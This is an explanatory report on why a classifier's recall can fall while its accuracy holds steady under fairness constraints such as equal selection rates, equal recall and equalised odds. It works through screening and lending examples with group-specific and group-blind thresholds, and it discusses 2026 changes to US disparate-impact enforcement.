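# Why recall can fall while accuracy holds steady when a fairness constraint equalises outcomes across groups

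## What accuracy, recall and precision count, and what a fairness constraint equalises

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will or will not repay, or scans with or without a tumour. A fairness constraint requires the classifier to treat groups of people, usually defined by a trait such as race, sex or age, alike on some statistical measure. Researchers who build these constraints mostly try to shrink the gap between groups while keeping as much of the original accuracy as they can, according to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023). But a small loss of accuracy does not show that the constraint did little harm. Accuracy can hold steady while the classifier misses many more of the cases it is meant to find, because fewer false alarms can offset the extra misses.

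### Four cells and six measures

Suppose a clinic runs a model on 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a disease. The model flags 60 people for follow-up. A confusion matrix is a table that counts people by whether the model flagged them and whether they have the disease.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Not cases | 30 (false positives) | 920 (true negatives) | 950 |
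| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the model flagged the person. Every measure that follows is a ratio of numbers in this table. The last column below gives the same measures for a model that flags nobody.

| Measure | What it counts | The clinic's model | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of people who are true cases | 50 of 1,000 = 5% | 5% |
| Selection rate | Share of people the model flags | 60 of 1,000 = 6% | 0% |
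| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | 950 of 1,000 = 95% | 95% |
| Recall (true-positive rate) | Share of true cases the model flags | 30 of 50 = 60% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who are true cases | 30 of 60 = 50% | undefined |
| False-positive rate | Share of people who are not cases but whom the model flags | 30 of 950 = 3.2% | 0% |

The useless model and the clinic's model are equally accurate because each makes 50 mistakes. The useless model misses 50 patients, while the clinic's model misses 20 and raises 30 false alarms, but accuracy counts either kind of mistake as one error. The useless model's accuracy rises as cases become rarer. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that for a cancer that fewer than 1% of people have, a model that always predicts "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate but has a recall of zero. They suggest that a health authority that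 can afford to screen only a fixed share of the population may do better to maximise recall within that limit.

### Why accuracy barely registers a loss of recall

The link between the measures is exact. A model's right decisions consist of the true cases it flags and the other people it leaves alone, so

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-positive rate)

If two models make decisions about the same people, the base rate is the same for both, and subtracting one line from the other leaves

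change in accuracy = base rate × change in recall − (1 − base rate) × change in false-positive rate

Switching off the clinic's model, so that it flags no one, lowers recall by 60 percentage points, which reduces accuracy by 0.05 × 60 = 3 points. It also lowers the false-positive rate by 3.16 points, which raises accuracy by 0.95 × 3.16 ≈ 3 points, so accuracy stays the same.

The base rate therefore determines how much each kind of error affects accuracy. When half the people are true cases, a one-point rise in the false-positive rate lowers accuracy as much as a one-point fall in recall. At a base rate of 5%, it lowers accuracy as much as a 19-point fall in recall, and at 1%, as much as a 99-point fall. At a base rate of 1%, a model's recall could drop from 80% to 40% and reduce accuracy by only 0.4 points, which a fall of about 0.4 points in the false-positive rate would offset. When true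 cases are common, recall has the larger effect. If nine applicants in ten would repay a loan, and "positive" means "will repay", accuracy follows recall closely, and the false-positive rate can change substantially with little effect on accuracy.

When a model stops flagging some people, it gains one correct decision for each person who was not a case and loses one for each person who was. Accuracy stays the same if exactly half of those people were true cases, as with the clinic's 30 cases and 30 non-cases. This is common because people close to the cut-off of a model built for accuracy have about a 50% chance of being true cases.

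The identity holds within each group and for everyone together. Overall accuracy weights each group by its number of people, while overall recall weights it by its number of true cases. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, a five-point fall in its accuracy lowers overall accuracy by half a point.

### Three rules for treating groups alike

After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in educational and employment testing tried to define a fair test mathematically. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, traced most of the fairness definitions now used in machine learning back to that work. This report covers three of those definitions.

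A model with equal selection rates flags the same share of every group, a rule computer scientists call demographic parity or statistical parity. Darlington described a version of it in 1971 and called it "starkly simple". US employment law has a looser version, the "four-fifths rule", which dates from 1978 and appears in the regulations of the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that polices discrimination at work. If a hiring procedure selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, enforcement agencies will generally take that as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires half of its male applicants would fall below the line if it hired fewer than 40% of the women. The rule therefore allows a gap that strict equality would not. Its legal standing is now in doubt because in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on unequal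 outcomes are unconstitutional. The opinion covers the 1978 guidelines but lacks the force of law, according to the law firm Crowell's alert *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In machine learning, *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) set the task of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a two-valued trait. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined statistical parity as requiring the people who receive a decision to have the same make-up as the population.

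Equal recall means the model finds true cases at the same rate in every group. Cole proposed this for tests in 1973. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) brought it into machine learning as "equal opportunity". In the paper's main example, lending, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. The rule does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

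Equal error rates require both recall and the false-positive rate to match across groups. Petersen and Novick considered an equivalent pair of conditions in 1976, and Hardt and colleagues named the rule "equalised odds".

A model that made no mistakes would satisfy equal recall and equal error rates, because every group would have a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero. It would break equal selection rates whenever the groups had different base rates, because it would flag exactly the true cases, and those would make up a larger share of one group. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in equal selection rates. They also object that a lender could meet the rule by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each.

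Equal selection rates have a practical advantage because anyone can check them without knowing who the true cases were. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason that many legal and professional frameworks rely on the measure. Recall is harder to check because it requires the true outcome for the people the model passed over, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An organisation can therefore show that its selection rates match without having any evidence of how many true cases it now misses.

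### Equal, but at what level?

All three rules compare rates between groups, but none sets how high or low those rates should be. Hardt and colleagues note that a model which gives everybody the same answer trivially satisfies equal error rates. For example, a model that flags nobody has a selection rate, recall and false-positive rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies all three rules.

A worked example from Bargh and colleagues shows that a less obviously broken model can also pass. A bank receives 8,000 mortgage applications and uses a model to select some for closer review, where "positive" means likely to repay on time. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repaid, a base rate of 33%. Of 2,000 young workers, 200 repaid, a base rate of 10%. In one case, the model selects 600 experienced workers who repaid and 1,200 who did not, along with 60 young workers who repaid and 540 who did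 not. The selection rate, recall and false-positive rate are all 30% in both groups. The model meets every rule, but it does no better than selecting three in ten applicants at random. Its accuracy is 59%, lower than the 72.5% it would have reached by selecting nobody.

The example's result does not depend on the numbers chosen. A group's selection rate is its base rate times recall, plus its share of actual negatives times the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same recall and false-positive rate but different base rates, their selection rates can be equal only when recall equals the false-positive rate, as in random selection. Bargh and colleagues also conclude that equal selection rates and equal error rates can both hold only if the base rates match or the model is random.

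Developers look for the model with the lowest weighted error among those that satisfy the fairness rule. They usually allow a small remaining gap between groups, because exact equality adds more error and is hard to reach with limited data. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) sets up the problem this way, with one number for the relative weight of the two kinds of error and another for the gap allowed. If the two kinds of error have equal weight, minimising error is the same as maximising accuracy, and recall has no separate protection. When the rule equalises selection rates, recall enters the problem only through its small share of accuracy. When the rule equalises recall, it limits only the difference between groups. If lowering the rate of the better-served group closes the gap while adding the least error, the optimisation will do that. Mittelstadt and colleagues call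 the result "levelling down". They propose a minimum rate constraint instead, which requires every group to reach a set level but doesn't require groups to match.

### Who bears the loss

A fall in recall hurts the people the model misses if being flagged would have benefited them. In lending and cancer screening, the missed cases are creditworthy people who go without a loan and patients who go without a diagnosis.

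In a fraud investigation, being flagged is a burden. Someone who cheats and isn't checked benefits, and the public loses money. The model most harms honest claimants whom it flags by mistake, so the false-positive rate measures the harm to them. Criminal justice is similar. COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, became a standard case in this literature after critics showed that it wrongly rated African American defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often. The first error is the one that harms defendants. When the tool misses someone who goes on to reoffend, the harm falls on a victim.

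Much of the theory assumes that being flagged is good. Yang and colleagues call the group with the higher rate "advantaged", and note that one can always make this fit by labelling the favourable outcome as the positive one. Relabelling doesn't affect the algebra, but it changes what terms such as recall measure. If "positive" means "left alone" in a fraud check, recall becomes the share of honest people whom the model leaves alone, and steady recall would not show how much fraud the checks find. The Coleridge Initiative's textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness* recommends settling the policy goal first and then finding the statistic that fits it, which in practice means asking who is worse off for each kind of mistake.

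### Where a constraint enters the model

*Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) lists three points at which developers can impose a fairness constraint: pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Pre-processing alters the training data, for instance by changing how many positive and negative examples each group contributes. In-processing adds the constraint to the objective that the model minimises during training. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and alters how its output becomes a decision.

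Most classifiers give each person a score and flag everyone above a threshold. Hardt and colleagues take an existing score and choose a separate threshold for each group, without retraining the model. Separate thresholds are enough to equalise recall, but equalising error rates can also require some randomness, so two people in the same group with the same score may get different decisions.

Using a separate threshold for each group requires knowing a person's group when the decision is made. A model that may use this information is group-aware, and one that may not is group-blind. Yang and colleagues observe that anti-discrimination law in areas such as credit and employment often forbids explicitly using race or sex in a prediction, including to choose the threshold, while medicine may have good reason to allow it. A group-blind model can still meet a fairness constraint, but only by changing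 its decisions for everyone with the features that tend to go with a group.

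## Two groups of 1,000 people: equal flagging rates worked through

Suppose a screening service covers two groups of 1,000 people each. Group A contains 100 people with a disease and group B contains 40. The service's model gives each person a calibrated score, so 30 in every 100 people who score 0.3 have the disease, and it flags anyone who scores above 0.5 for a follow-up scan. It flags 100 people in A, of whom 70 have the disease, and 30 in B, of whom 20 do. The service is allowed to use group membership when deciding whom to flag.

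The model misses 50 cases and raises 40 false alarms, which makes 90 mistakes in 2,000 people. Its accuracy is therefore 95.5%, its recall 64.3% (90 of 140 cases) and its precision 69.2% (90 of 130 flagged people). It flags 10% of A and 3% of B, so the selection rates differ by seven percentage points.

The service will want to flag the people with the highest scores first, whatever common rate it picks. The result then depends on how many people with the disease are at each place in the ranking.

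| Place in the group's ranking by score | With the disease, group A | With the disease, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 28 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 31 to 60 | 22 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| 61 to 100 | 20 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 30 of 900 | 2 of 900 |

In group A, the 40 people ranked 61 to 100 have scores just above 0.5, and in group B, the 30 people ranked 31 to 60 have scores just below it. About half of the people in each set have the disease, but the model flags only the set in A.

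### Three ways to reach equal rates

The service can flag fewer people in A, more people in B, or do some of each.

| | Flagged in A (with the disease) | Flagged in B (with the disease) | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 (70) | 30 (20) | 95.5% | 64.3% | 69.2% | – |
| Meet at 60 | 60 (50) | 60 (35) | 95.5% | 60.7% | 70.8% | 70 |
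| Cut A to 30 | 30 (28) | 30 (20) | 94.8% | 34.3% | 80.0% | 70 |
| Raise B to 100 | 100 (70) | 100 (38) | 93.8% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 70 |

Any common number between 30 and 100 changes exactly 70 decisions, because every place that A keeps is one more that B must gain.

If the model flags 60 people in each group, it still makes 90 mistakes, but 55 are now missed cases and 35 are false alarms. Accuracy and precision show no loss, but recall falls by 3.6 points. That fall understates the change for individuals. Forty people in A lose their follow-up scan, 20 of whom have the disease, while 30 people in B gain one, 15 of whom have it. The model catches five fewer cases overall, but 35 people with the disease get a different result from before.

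Cutting A to 30 is far worse for patients. The model finds 48 of the 140 cases, barely half as many as before, but accuracy drops by only 0.7 points. Raising B to 100 finds the most cases of any option, 108, but has the lowest accuracy. A developer who maximises accuracy will therefore set both groups at 60. Without that option, the developer would cut A rather than raise B, although cutting A finds 60 fewer patients.

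### What a changed decision costs

A person who scores p has the disease with probability p. Flagging that person is correct with probability p, and not flagging them is correct with probability 1 − p. Switching from the decision more likely to be correct to the other one lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|. This loss is 0.8 for a score of 0.9, 0.1 for a score of 0.55, and zero for a score of 0.5.

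When the service cuts the number of people flagged in A to 30, it drops 70 people, of whom 42 have the disease. Their average score is 0.6, so dropping each person loses 0.2 right decisions on average, or 14 in total. Raising the number flagged in B to 100 adds 70 people, of whom 18 have the disease. Their average score is about 0.26, and the service makes 34 fewer right decisions. Flagging 60 people in each group changes only decisions about people who score close to 0.5, so the number of right decisions stays the same.

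Raising B's flagging rate lowers accuracy more than cutting the other group's rate, because B has few likely cases left to flag. Only five of the 940 people outside its 60 highest scorers have the disease. This pattern is usual when cases are rare and most people score far below one half. If most people had the disease, scores would cluster near the top and cutting could lower accuracy more.

Menon and Williamson (2018) use the same accounting in *The cost of fairness in binary classification* to study the best possible accuracy at a given level of fairness. Only people whose decision changes add to the loss of accuracy, each in proportion to the distance between their score and the cut-off. They relate the size of this loss to how closely a person's chance of being a true case tracks their chance of belonging to a particular group. If the two are unrelated, a model flags the groups at similar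 rates anyway, so a fairness rule reduces accuracy only slightly. If nearly all the high scorers belong to one group, equal flagging rates require changing decisions about people far from the cut-off.

### Why accuracy is flat at one half

Meeting at 60 left accuracy unchanged because of where the threshold was. Call the threshold t, and let g(t) be the density of people there, meaning the share of the population per unit of score. A narrow band of scores of width d then holds a share g(t) × d of the population. If the model raises its threshold by d, it stops flagging the people in that band. A share t of them are true cases, whom the model now misses. The other 1 − t are not, and the model now gets them right. So

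change in accuracy = (1 − 2t) × g(t) × d

change in recall = − t × g(t) × d ÷ base rate

Accuracy is at its maximum at t = 0.5, so its rate of change there is zero whatever the density. Recall still changes, and the change is large when cases are rare because the base rate is in the denominator. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) gives 0.5 as the best threshold when the scores estimate probabilities and the two kinds of error count equally.

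These formulas describe very small shifts. For a larger one, suppose that 7% of 2,000 people are true cases, as before, and that 20 people have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 means these 20 are no longer flagged, and 11 of them are true cases. Recall falls by 7.9 percentage points and accuracy by 0.1. Raising the threshold only to 0.55 removes ten people, which lowers recall by about 3.8 points and accuracy by 0.025. Halving the shift roughly halves the loss of recall but quarters the loss of accuracy, so accuracy is least informative when the adjustment is small.

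Precision also rises when the model stops flagging people at the threshold, so it doesn't reveal the loss of recall either. Those people have a 50% chance of being true cases, compared with 69% for the average person the model flags.

### Same accuracy, different recall

Because accuracy is flat near the threshold, several models can satisfy a fairness rule with the same accuracy but find very different numbers of cases. For example, the original model finds 70% of the cases in A and 50% in B. To equalise recall, the service could flag 16 more people in B, eight of whom have the disease, which raises recall there to 70%. Or it could stop flagging 40 people in A, 20 of whom have the disease, which lowers recall there to 50%. Accuracy is 95.5% either way, but overall recall is 70% with the first change and 50% with the second.

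If the fairness rule allows some difference between the groups' flagging rates, recall can vary even more at the same accuracy. Suppose the service must flag B at no less than four-fifths of A's rate. It could flag 74 people in A and 60 in B, and find 92 cases, two more than the original model. It could also flag 60 people in A and 48 in B, and find 79. Both options meet the rule and make 90 mistakes. If the developer's objective includes only accuracy and the fairness rule, small errors in the estimated scores determine whether the service finds 92 cases or 79.

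Real scores rarely bunch so neatly around one half, and then one pair of thresholds is strictly the most accurate.

### The thresholds that lose the least accuracy

Suppose that the service closes the gap in selection rates one person at a time. If it stops flagging the lowest scorer still flagged in A, at threshold t<sub>A</sub>, it loses 2t<sub>A</sub> − 1 of a right decision, and the gap shrinks by one divided by the size of A. If it flags one more person in B, at threshold t<sub>B</sub>, it loses 1 − 2t<sub>B</sub>, and the gap shrinks by one divided by the size of B. Whenever one of these routes closes the gap more cheaply, the service can save accuracy by using it more and the other less. At the best pair of thresholds the two prices are equal:

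size of A × (t<sub>A</sub> − 0.5) = size of B × (0.5 − t<sub>B</sub>)

The threshold rises for the group that the model flags more and falls for the other group, and each shift is inversely proportional to the group's size. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, write the rule as

threshold = 1/2 ± λ ÷ (2 × the group's share of the population)

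with the plus sign for the group that the model flags more. The number λ is the price of the last step towards equality. At λ = 0.1, closing the last percentage point of the gap costs a tenth of a point of accuracy. With no constraint λ is zero and both thresholds are 0.5, so the earliest steps are almost free. If λ ever reached a group's share of the population, that group's threshold would be 1 or 0, and the model would flag none of its members or all of them.

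*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) gives a general proof using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test for a given false positive rate. With more than two groups, the threshold shifts multiplied by the group sizes add up to zero, so some thresholds must rise and others fall. If many people share the same score, the most accurate model may have to choose among them at random. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) makes the rule adjustable with one number that sets how far apart the thresholds are. When that number is zero, both thresholds return to one half.

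The example shows the rule if the scores are spread out a little, so that the 40 people in A who were just above the line have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6, and the 30 people in B who were just below it have scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5. Because the groups are the same size, the thresholds move equally far, to 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, and the model again flags 60 people in each group. On average, 22 of the 40 people it drops are true cases, as are 13.5 of the 30 it adds. The model therefore gets seven fewer decisions right, which lowers accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, and finds 8.5 fewer cases, which lowers recall by about six percentage points.

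If the density is constant around the line, the accuracy lost has a simple form:

accuracy lost = gap² ÷ (density in A ÷ A's share + density in B ÷ B's share)

Here each density is the share of the group's members per unit of score, 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B. The gap is 0.07, so the accuracy loss is 0.0049 ÷ 1.4, or 0.35 percentage points. Closing half the gap would reduce accuracy by a quarter as much. Zeng and colleagues prove more generally that, under all three rules in this report, each further step towards equality reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

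When the groups differ in size, the common selection rate settles close to the larger group's original rate. If the rates and densities stay the same but B is a tenth of the population, B's threshold moves to about 0.30 and A's to about 0.52, so B's moves nine times as far, and both groups are selected at a rate of about 9%. If A is the tenth instead, the thresholds move to about 0.66 in A and 0.48 in B, and the common rate is about 3.5%. Under the same rule and accuracy target, a small group's selection rate can therefore change a great deal, rising if the model used to flag that group less often than the larger one and falling if it used to flag it more often.

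### Why the total number flagged usually falls

The accuracy-maximising rule fixes how many people the model adds for each person it drops. The share of the population that loses its place is A's share, times the density in A, times the shift in A's threshold. Since the shift is λ ÷ (2 × A's share), the group's size cancels and leaves λ/2 times the density in A. The same steps for B give λ/2 times the density in B. So, for small shifts,

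change in share flagged = − λ/2 × (density in A − density in B)

Equalising flagging rates reduces the total number of people flagged when the group that the model flagged more often has a larger share of its members near the threshold. In the example, the 40 people near the threshold in A lose their flags and the 30 in B gain them, so the number flagged falls from 130 to 120. About half the people near the threshold are true cases, so recall also falls, by about half the drop in the share of people flagged, divided by the base rate.

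When cases are rare, equal flagging rates usually reduce the total number of people flagged and lower recall. The group with the higher base rate tends to have more people with scores around one half, as well as more above it, while most of the other group is far below. The effect can reverse when cases are common, as with loan applicants of whom nine in ten would repay. Most of the group with the higher approval rate may score comfortably above one half, while more of the other group is close to it. Equal selection rates then increase approvals and raise recall. The total can change under this rule unless the number of places is fixed, as it is in many public programmes.

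Equal recall leads to a different balance. Dropping a person who scores t from A lowers A's recall by t divided by the number of true cases in A, so what matters is how many true cases a group has and not how many people. Sharma and colleagues give the threshold as

threshold = 1 ÷ (2 ∓ λ ÷ the group's true cases as a share of the whole population)

with the minus sign for the group whose recall was higher. For small adjustments the shift is inversely proportional to the number of true cases. A has 100 and B has 40, so B's threshold would fall two and a half times as far as A's would rise. With the densities above, the model would find nearly two more cases in B for each one it gave up in A, and overall recall would go up. The same accuracy target applied to the same people lowers recall under equal selection rates and raises it under equal recall.

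### Which way each group moves

The direction in which each group moves does not depend on the particular scores in this example. Yang and colleagues prove this for the most accurate group-aware model that meets a fairness rule, for any smooth distribution of scores and any relative weighting of the two errors. Unless the model already met the rule, the threshold rises for the advantaged group, which has the higher rate on the measure that the rule equalises, and falls for the other group. The advantaged group's rate therefore never rises, and the disadvantaged group's never falls. A stricter tolerance moves both rates further in the same directions.

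Precision moves the opposite way. It rises or stays the same in the advantaged group, where the model drops the flagged people least likely to be cases, and falls or stays the same in the disadvantaged group, where the model adds people less likely to be cases than those it already flagged. When the model flags 60 people in each group, precision rises from 70% to 83% in A and falls from 67% to 58% in B. Yang and colleagues warn that in lending, more of the newly approved borrowers default, which damages their credit records and makes their group look riskier, while some creditworthy people in the other group go without a loan.

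The theorems imply that both thresholds have to move, so a group-aware model that levels down by lowering A's flagging rate and leaving B's unchanged loses accuracy as well as recall. A developer with such a model has fitted it poorly or imposed a restriction that the fairness rule did not contain. The theorems give no such guarantee for a model that cannot use group membership, and both groups' flagging rates can fall together.

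But the theorems constrain each group only relative to its own starting point. They do not determine the total, and they do not prevent the groups from swapping rank on a measure that the rule does not equalise. The original model's recall was 70% in A and 50% in B. When 60 people are flagged in each group, recall is 50% in A and 87.5% in B. The gap has almost doubled and now favours B, because 60 flags can cover a much larger share of B's 40 true cases than of A's 100.

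*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) found a similar reversal in models trained to withstand small hostile changes to their inputs, under progressively tighter limits on the gap in selection rates. For a logistic regression, the gap in recall went from 9.76 points in one group's favour to 19.87 points in the other's. For a small neural network, it went from 1.75 points to 22.50 points the other way. Around the point where the average recall gap crossed zero, the gap varied between training runs by more than its average, so no setting reliably gave equal recall. At one intermediate limit, measured on unaltered inputs, the logistic model's selection rate fell by 8.39 points in one group and rose by only 0.95 in the other. The accuracy-maximising rule would give a split that uneven if the group whose selection rate fell were much smaller, or had far more people near the cutoff.

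### When the threshold is not one half

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, and a screening service is unlikely to see them that way. If a missed case is as bad as w false alarms, flagging someone who scores p is worthwhile when p × w exceeds 1 − p, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + w). With w = 4, the threshold is 0.2.

That changes which of the three options is best. Going from 60 flagged in each group to 100 finds 23 more cases and raises 57 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed case counts for more than about 2.5 false alarms, which means a threshold below 0.29. Going from 60 down to 30 misses 37 more cases and avoids 23 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm counts for more than about 1.6 missed cases, which means a threshold above 0.62. Between those two thresholds, flagging 60 in each group remains the best of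 the three. A service that counts a missed case as four false alarms should raise B to 100, even though that option has the lowest accuracy. It should also reconsider its original model, which was tuned for a different objective and probably flags too few people in A as well.

The rule for group thresholds still applies. Yang and colleagues start from the threshold the costs imply and move the two groups' thresholds in opposite directions, again in inverse proportion to group size for equal selection rates. Small moves from that starting point now barely change the total cost of errors, weighted by how much each kind matters, but they do change accuracy. The next table uses the same exchange as before, with 40 people dropped in A and 30 added in B, and supposes that they all score close to the threshold. The population still has 140 true cases.

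| Threshold | True cases among the 40 dropped | True cases among the 30 added | Change in recall | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 6 | −1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | −3.6 points | 0 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 24 | −5.7 points | −0.3 points |

At a threshold of 0.2, most people near the cutoff are not true cases, so removing more flags there than the model adds raises accuracy, even though the model finds fewer patients. A service with good reason to set a low threshold could therefore report that its fairness constraint had made the model more accurate. At 0.8, accuracy and recall both fall, but recall falls 19 times as far.

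Some tools maximise balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of non-cases that the model leaves unflagged. This gives errors on the rarer class more weight and moves the best threshold from 0.5 to the base rate, which is 0.07 in the example. Ordinary accuracy can then drop sharply for reasons that have little to do with fairness. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compared a tool of this kind, which sets thresholds to satisfy equal error rates, with models that kept their default thresholds. The tool's accuracy in the worst-off subgroup was 13.3 points lower, but its balanced accuracy there was only 3.2 points lower, so most of the apparent loss came from the different objective.

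The same caution applies to the widely varying accuracy losses in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a set of eight evaluations in different fields. In one evaluation, three models closed 96 to 97% of the gap in selection rates. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) lost one percentage point of accuracy, while the other two models lost 14.8 and 15.9 points. Those two losses are far larger than the ones in the worked example, partly because the adjusted models had a different decision objective. Without knowing that objective, a reader cannot tell how much of a 15-point loss came from equalising selection rates.

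Moving the threshold far enough can also remove a gap without any fairness constraint. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* found that very low thresholds gave models that treated almost everyone alike on two standard datasets. Accuracy was 50% at every threshold below 0.3 on the COMPAS data about reoffending, and 70% at every threshold below 0.2 on a German dataset of credit applicants. Measured unfairness was close to zero in both.

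## Credit decisions that may not use group membership

The most accurate way to equalise selection rates is to set a separate threshold for each group, but American lenders generally cannot do this. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions that explicitly depend on race or sex. A lender that wants equal approval rates across groups has to use features such as income or debt instead.

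US courts have also held that the Act prohibits disparate impact, meaning neutral-looking practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. This gave lenders a legal reason to compare approval rates, but federal agencies have now largely abandoned disparate-impact liability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Act, has removed it from them, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group representing the plaintiffs. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

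The Bureau also prohibited some special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. Seven agencies withdrew their 2022 guidance encouraging those programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second suit against the Bureau's changes on 29 October (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Unless the courts restore the old rules, a lender under federal law has less reason to equalise approval rates, and it still can't use the most accurate method of doing so because the ban on using race or sex remains.

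Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, criticise the older approach for a different reason, arguing that it focused on gaps in approval rates and interest rates and overlooked other disparities that matter for access to credit. In lending, recall is the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan, and it can fall in every group while the approval gap shrinks.

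### Thresholds that depend on who shares your features

Yang and colleagues give the most accurate group-blind rule. Suppose that A is the group with the higher approval rate. With λ as the price of the last step towards equality, as in the previous section, and both kinds of error counting equally, the rule for equal selection rates is

threshold = 1/2 + λ/2 × (A's share of people with these features ÷ A's share of all applicants − B's share of people with these features ÷ B's share of all applicants)

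The threshold for people with a given set of features rises if A's share of them is larger than its share of all applicants, and falls if the same is true of B. If the features reveal a person's group with certainty, the formula reduces to the group-specific thresholds of the previous section. When the constraint is equal recall, the shares count only people who would repay.

The rule can change the order in which a lender ranks applicants. Suppose the groups are the same size and λ is 0.2. If 90% of the people with an applicant's features belong to A, the applicant's threshold is 0.66, and if 55% do, it is 0.52. The lender then refuses an applicant with a 65% chance of repaying who faces the first threshold and approves one with a 53% chance who faces the second, even if both belong to B. Precision can therefore rise or fall in either group, whereas with group-specific thresholds it never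 falls in A or rises in B.

Yang and colleagues call candidates "masked" if their features are typical of the other group. A member of B whose features are typical of A faces the higher threshold, and a member of A whose features are typical of B gets the lower one. Refusals and new approvals can therefore occur in both groups, and each group's totals depend on how its members are spread across the features.

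Approval rates can fall in both groups. Yang and colleagues prove that neither rate can rise if everyone the lender originally approved has A-like features and refusing any of them closes the gap with no more loss than approving anyone with B-like features. Neither rate can fall if the lender already approves everyone with A-like features and new approvals always close the gap with less loss than refusals. These conditions are strict, and outside them the direction depends on the data and on how large a gap the rule allows.

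### Four hundred loan applicants

Suppose a lender receives 200 applications from each group. The features it may use sort the applicants into three profiles, and it approves anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. It then limits the gap in approval rates to five percentage points. At λ = 0.2 the rule gives these thresholds:

| Profile | Applicants (A, B) | Would repay | Original decision | New threshold | New decision |
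|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70 (40, 30) | 63 (90%) | Approve | 0.53 | Approve |
| Borderline | 100 (80, 20) | 52 (52%) | Approve | 0.62 | Refuse |
| Weak | 230 (80, 150) | 23 (10%) | Refuse | 0.44 | Refuse |

The only change is that the lender now refuses the borderline profile.

| | Original model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 120 (60%) | 40 (20%) |
| Approved in B | 50 (25%) | 30 (15%) |
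| Gap in approval rates | 35 points | 5 points |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Recall | 83% | 46% |
| Precision | 68% | 90% |

The lender refuses 52 people who would have repaid and 48 who would not, so it makes four fewer right decisions. This narrows the gap by 30 points and lowers accuracy by one point, but it lowers recall by 37 points. Twenty of the people who lose a loan are masked members of B, the group the constraint was meant to help. If people with the same profile repay at the same rate in both groups, recall falls from 91% to 42% in A and from 71% to 52% in B.

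A lender allowed to use group membership could reach the same five-point gap by refusing 60 of the 80 borderline applicants in A and none in B. Under the same assumption, its accuracy would be 79.9% and its recall 61%. A group-blind lender is therefore only slightly less accurate, but it refuses about 21 more creditworthy people.

The theorem does not guarantee this outcome, because the strong profile is also slightly more typical of A and refusing it would reduce accuracy more than approving the weak one. B's approval rate rises instead if the lender requires exactly equal rates. The most accurate way to close the remaining five-point gap is to approve about 33 of the 230 weak applicants at random. Both groups' approval rates are then about 26%, slightly above B's original rate, and accuracy drops to 73%. Yang and colleagues note that tightening the tolerance can reverse the direction in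 which a group's rate moves. A lender that stopped at a five-point gap could report a loss of one accuracy point, but B would have been better off without the constraint.

### Models trained with group data and used without it

Developers often use group membership during training but withhold it from the finished model. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) call these methods "disparate learning processes" and prove that, for any given pair of selection rates, the resulting model is no more accurate than one that uses a separate threshold for each group.

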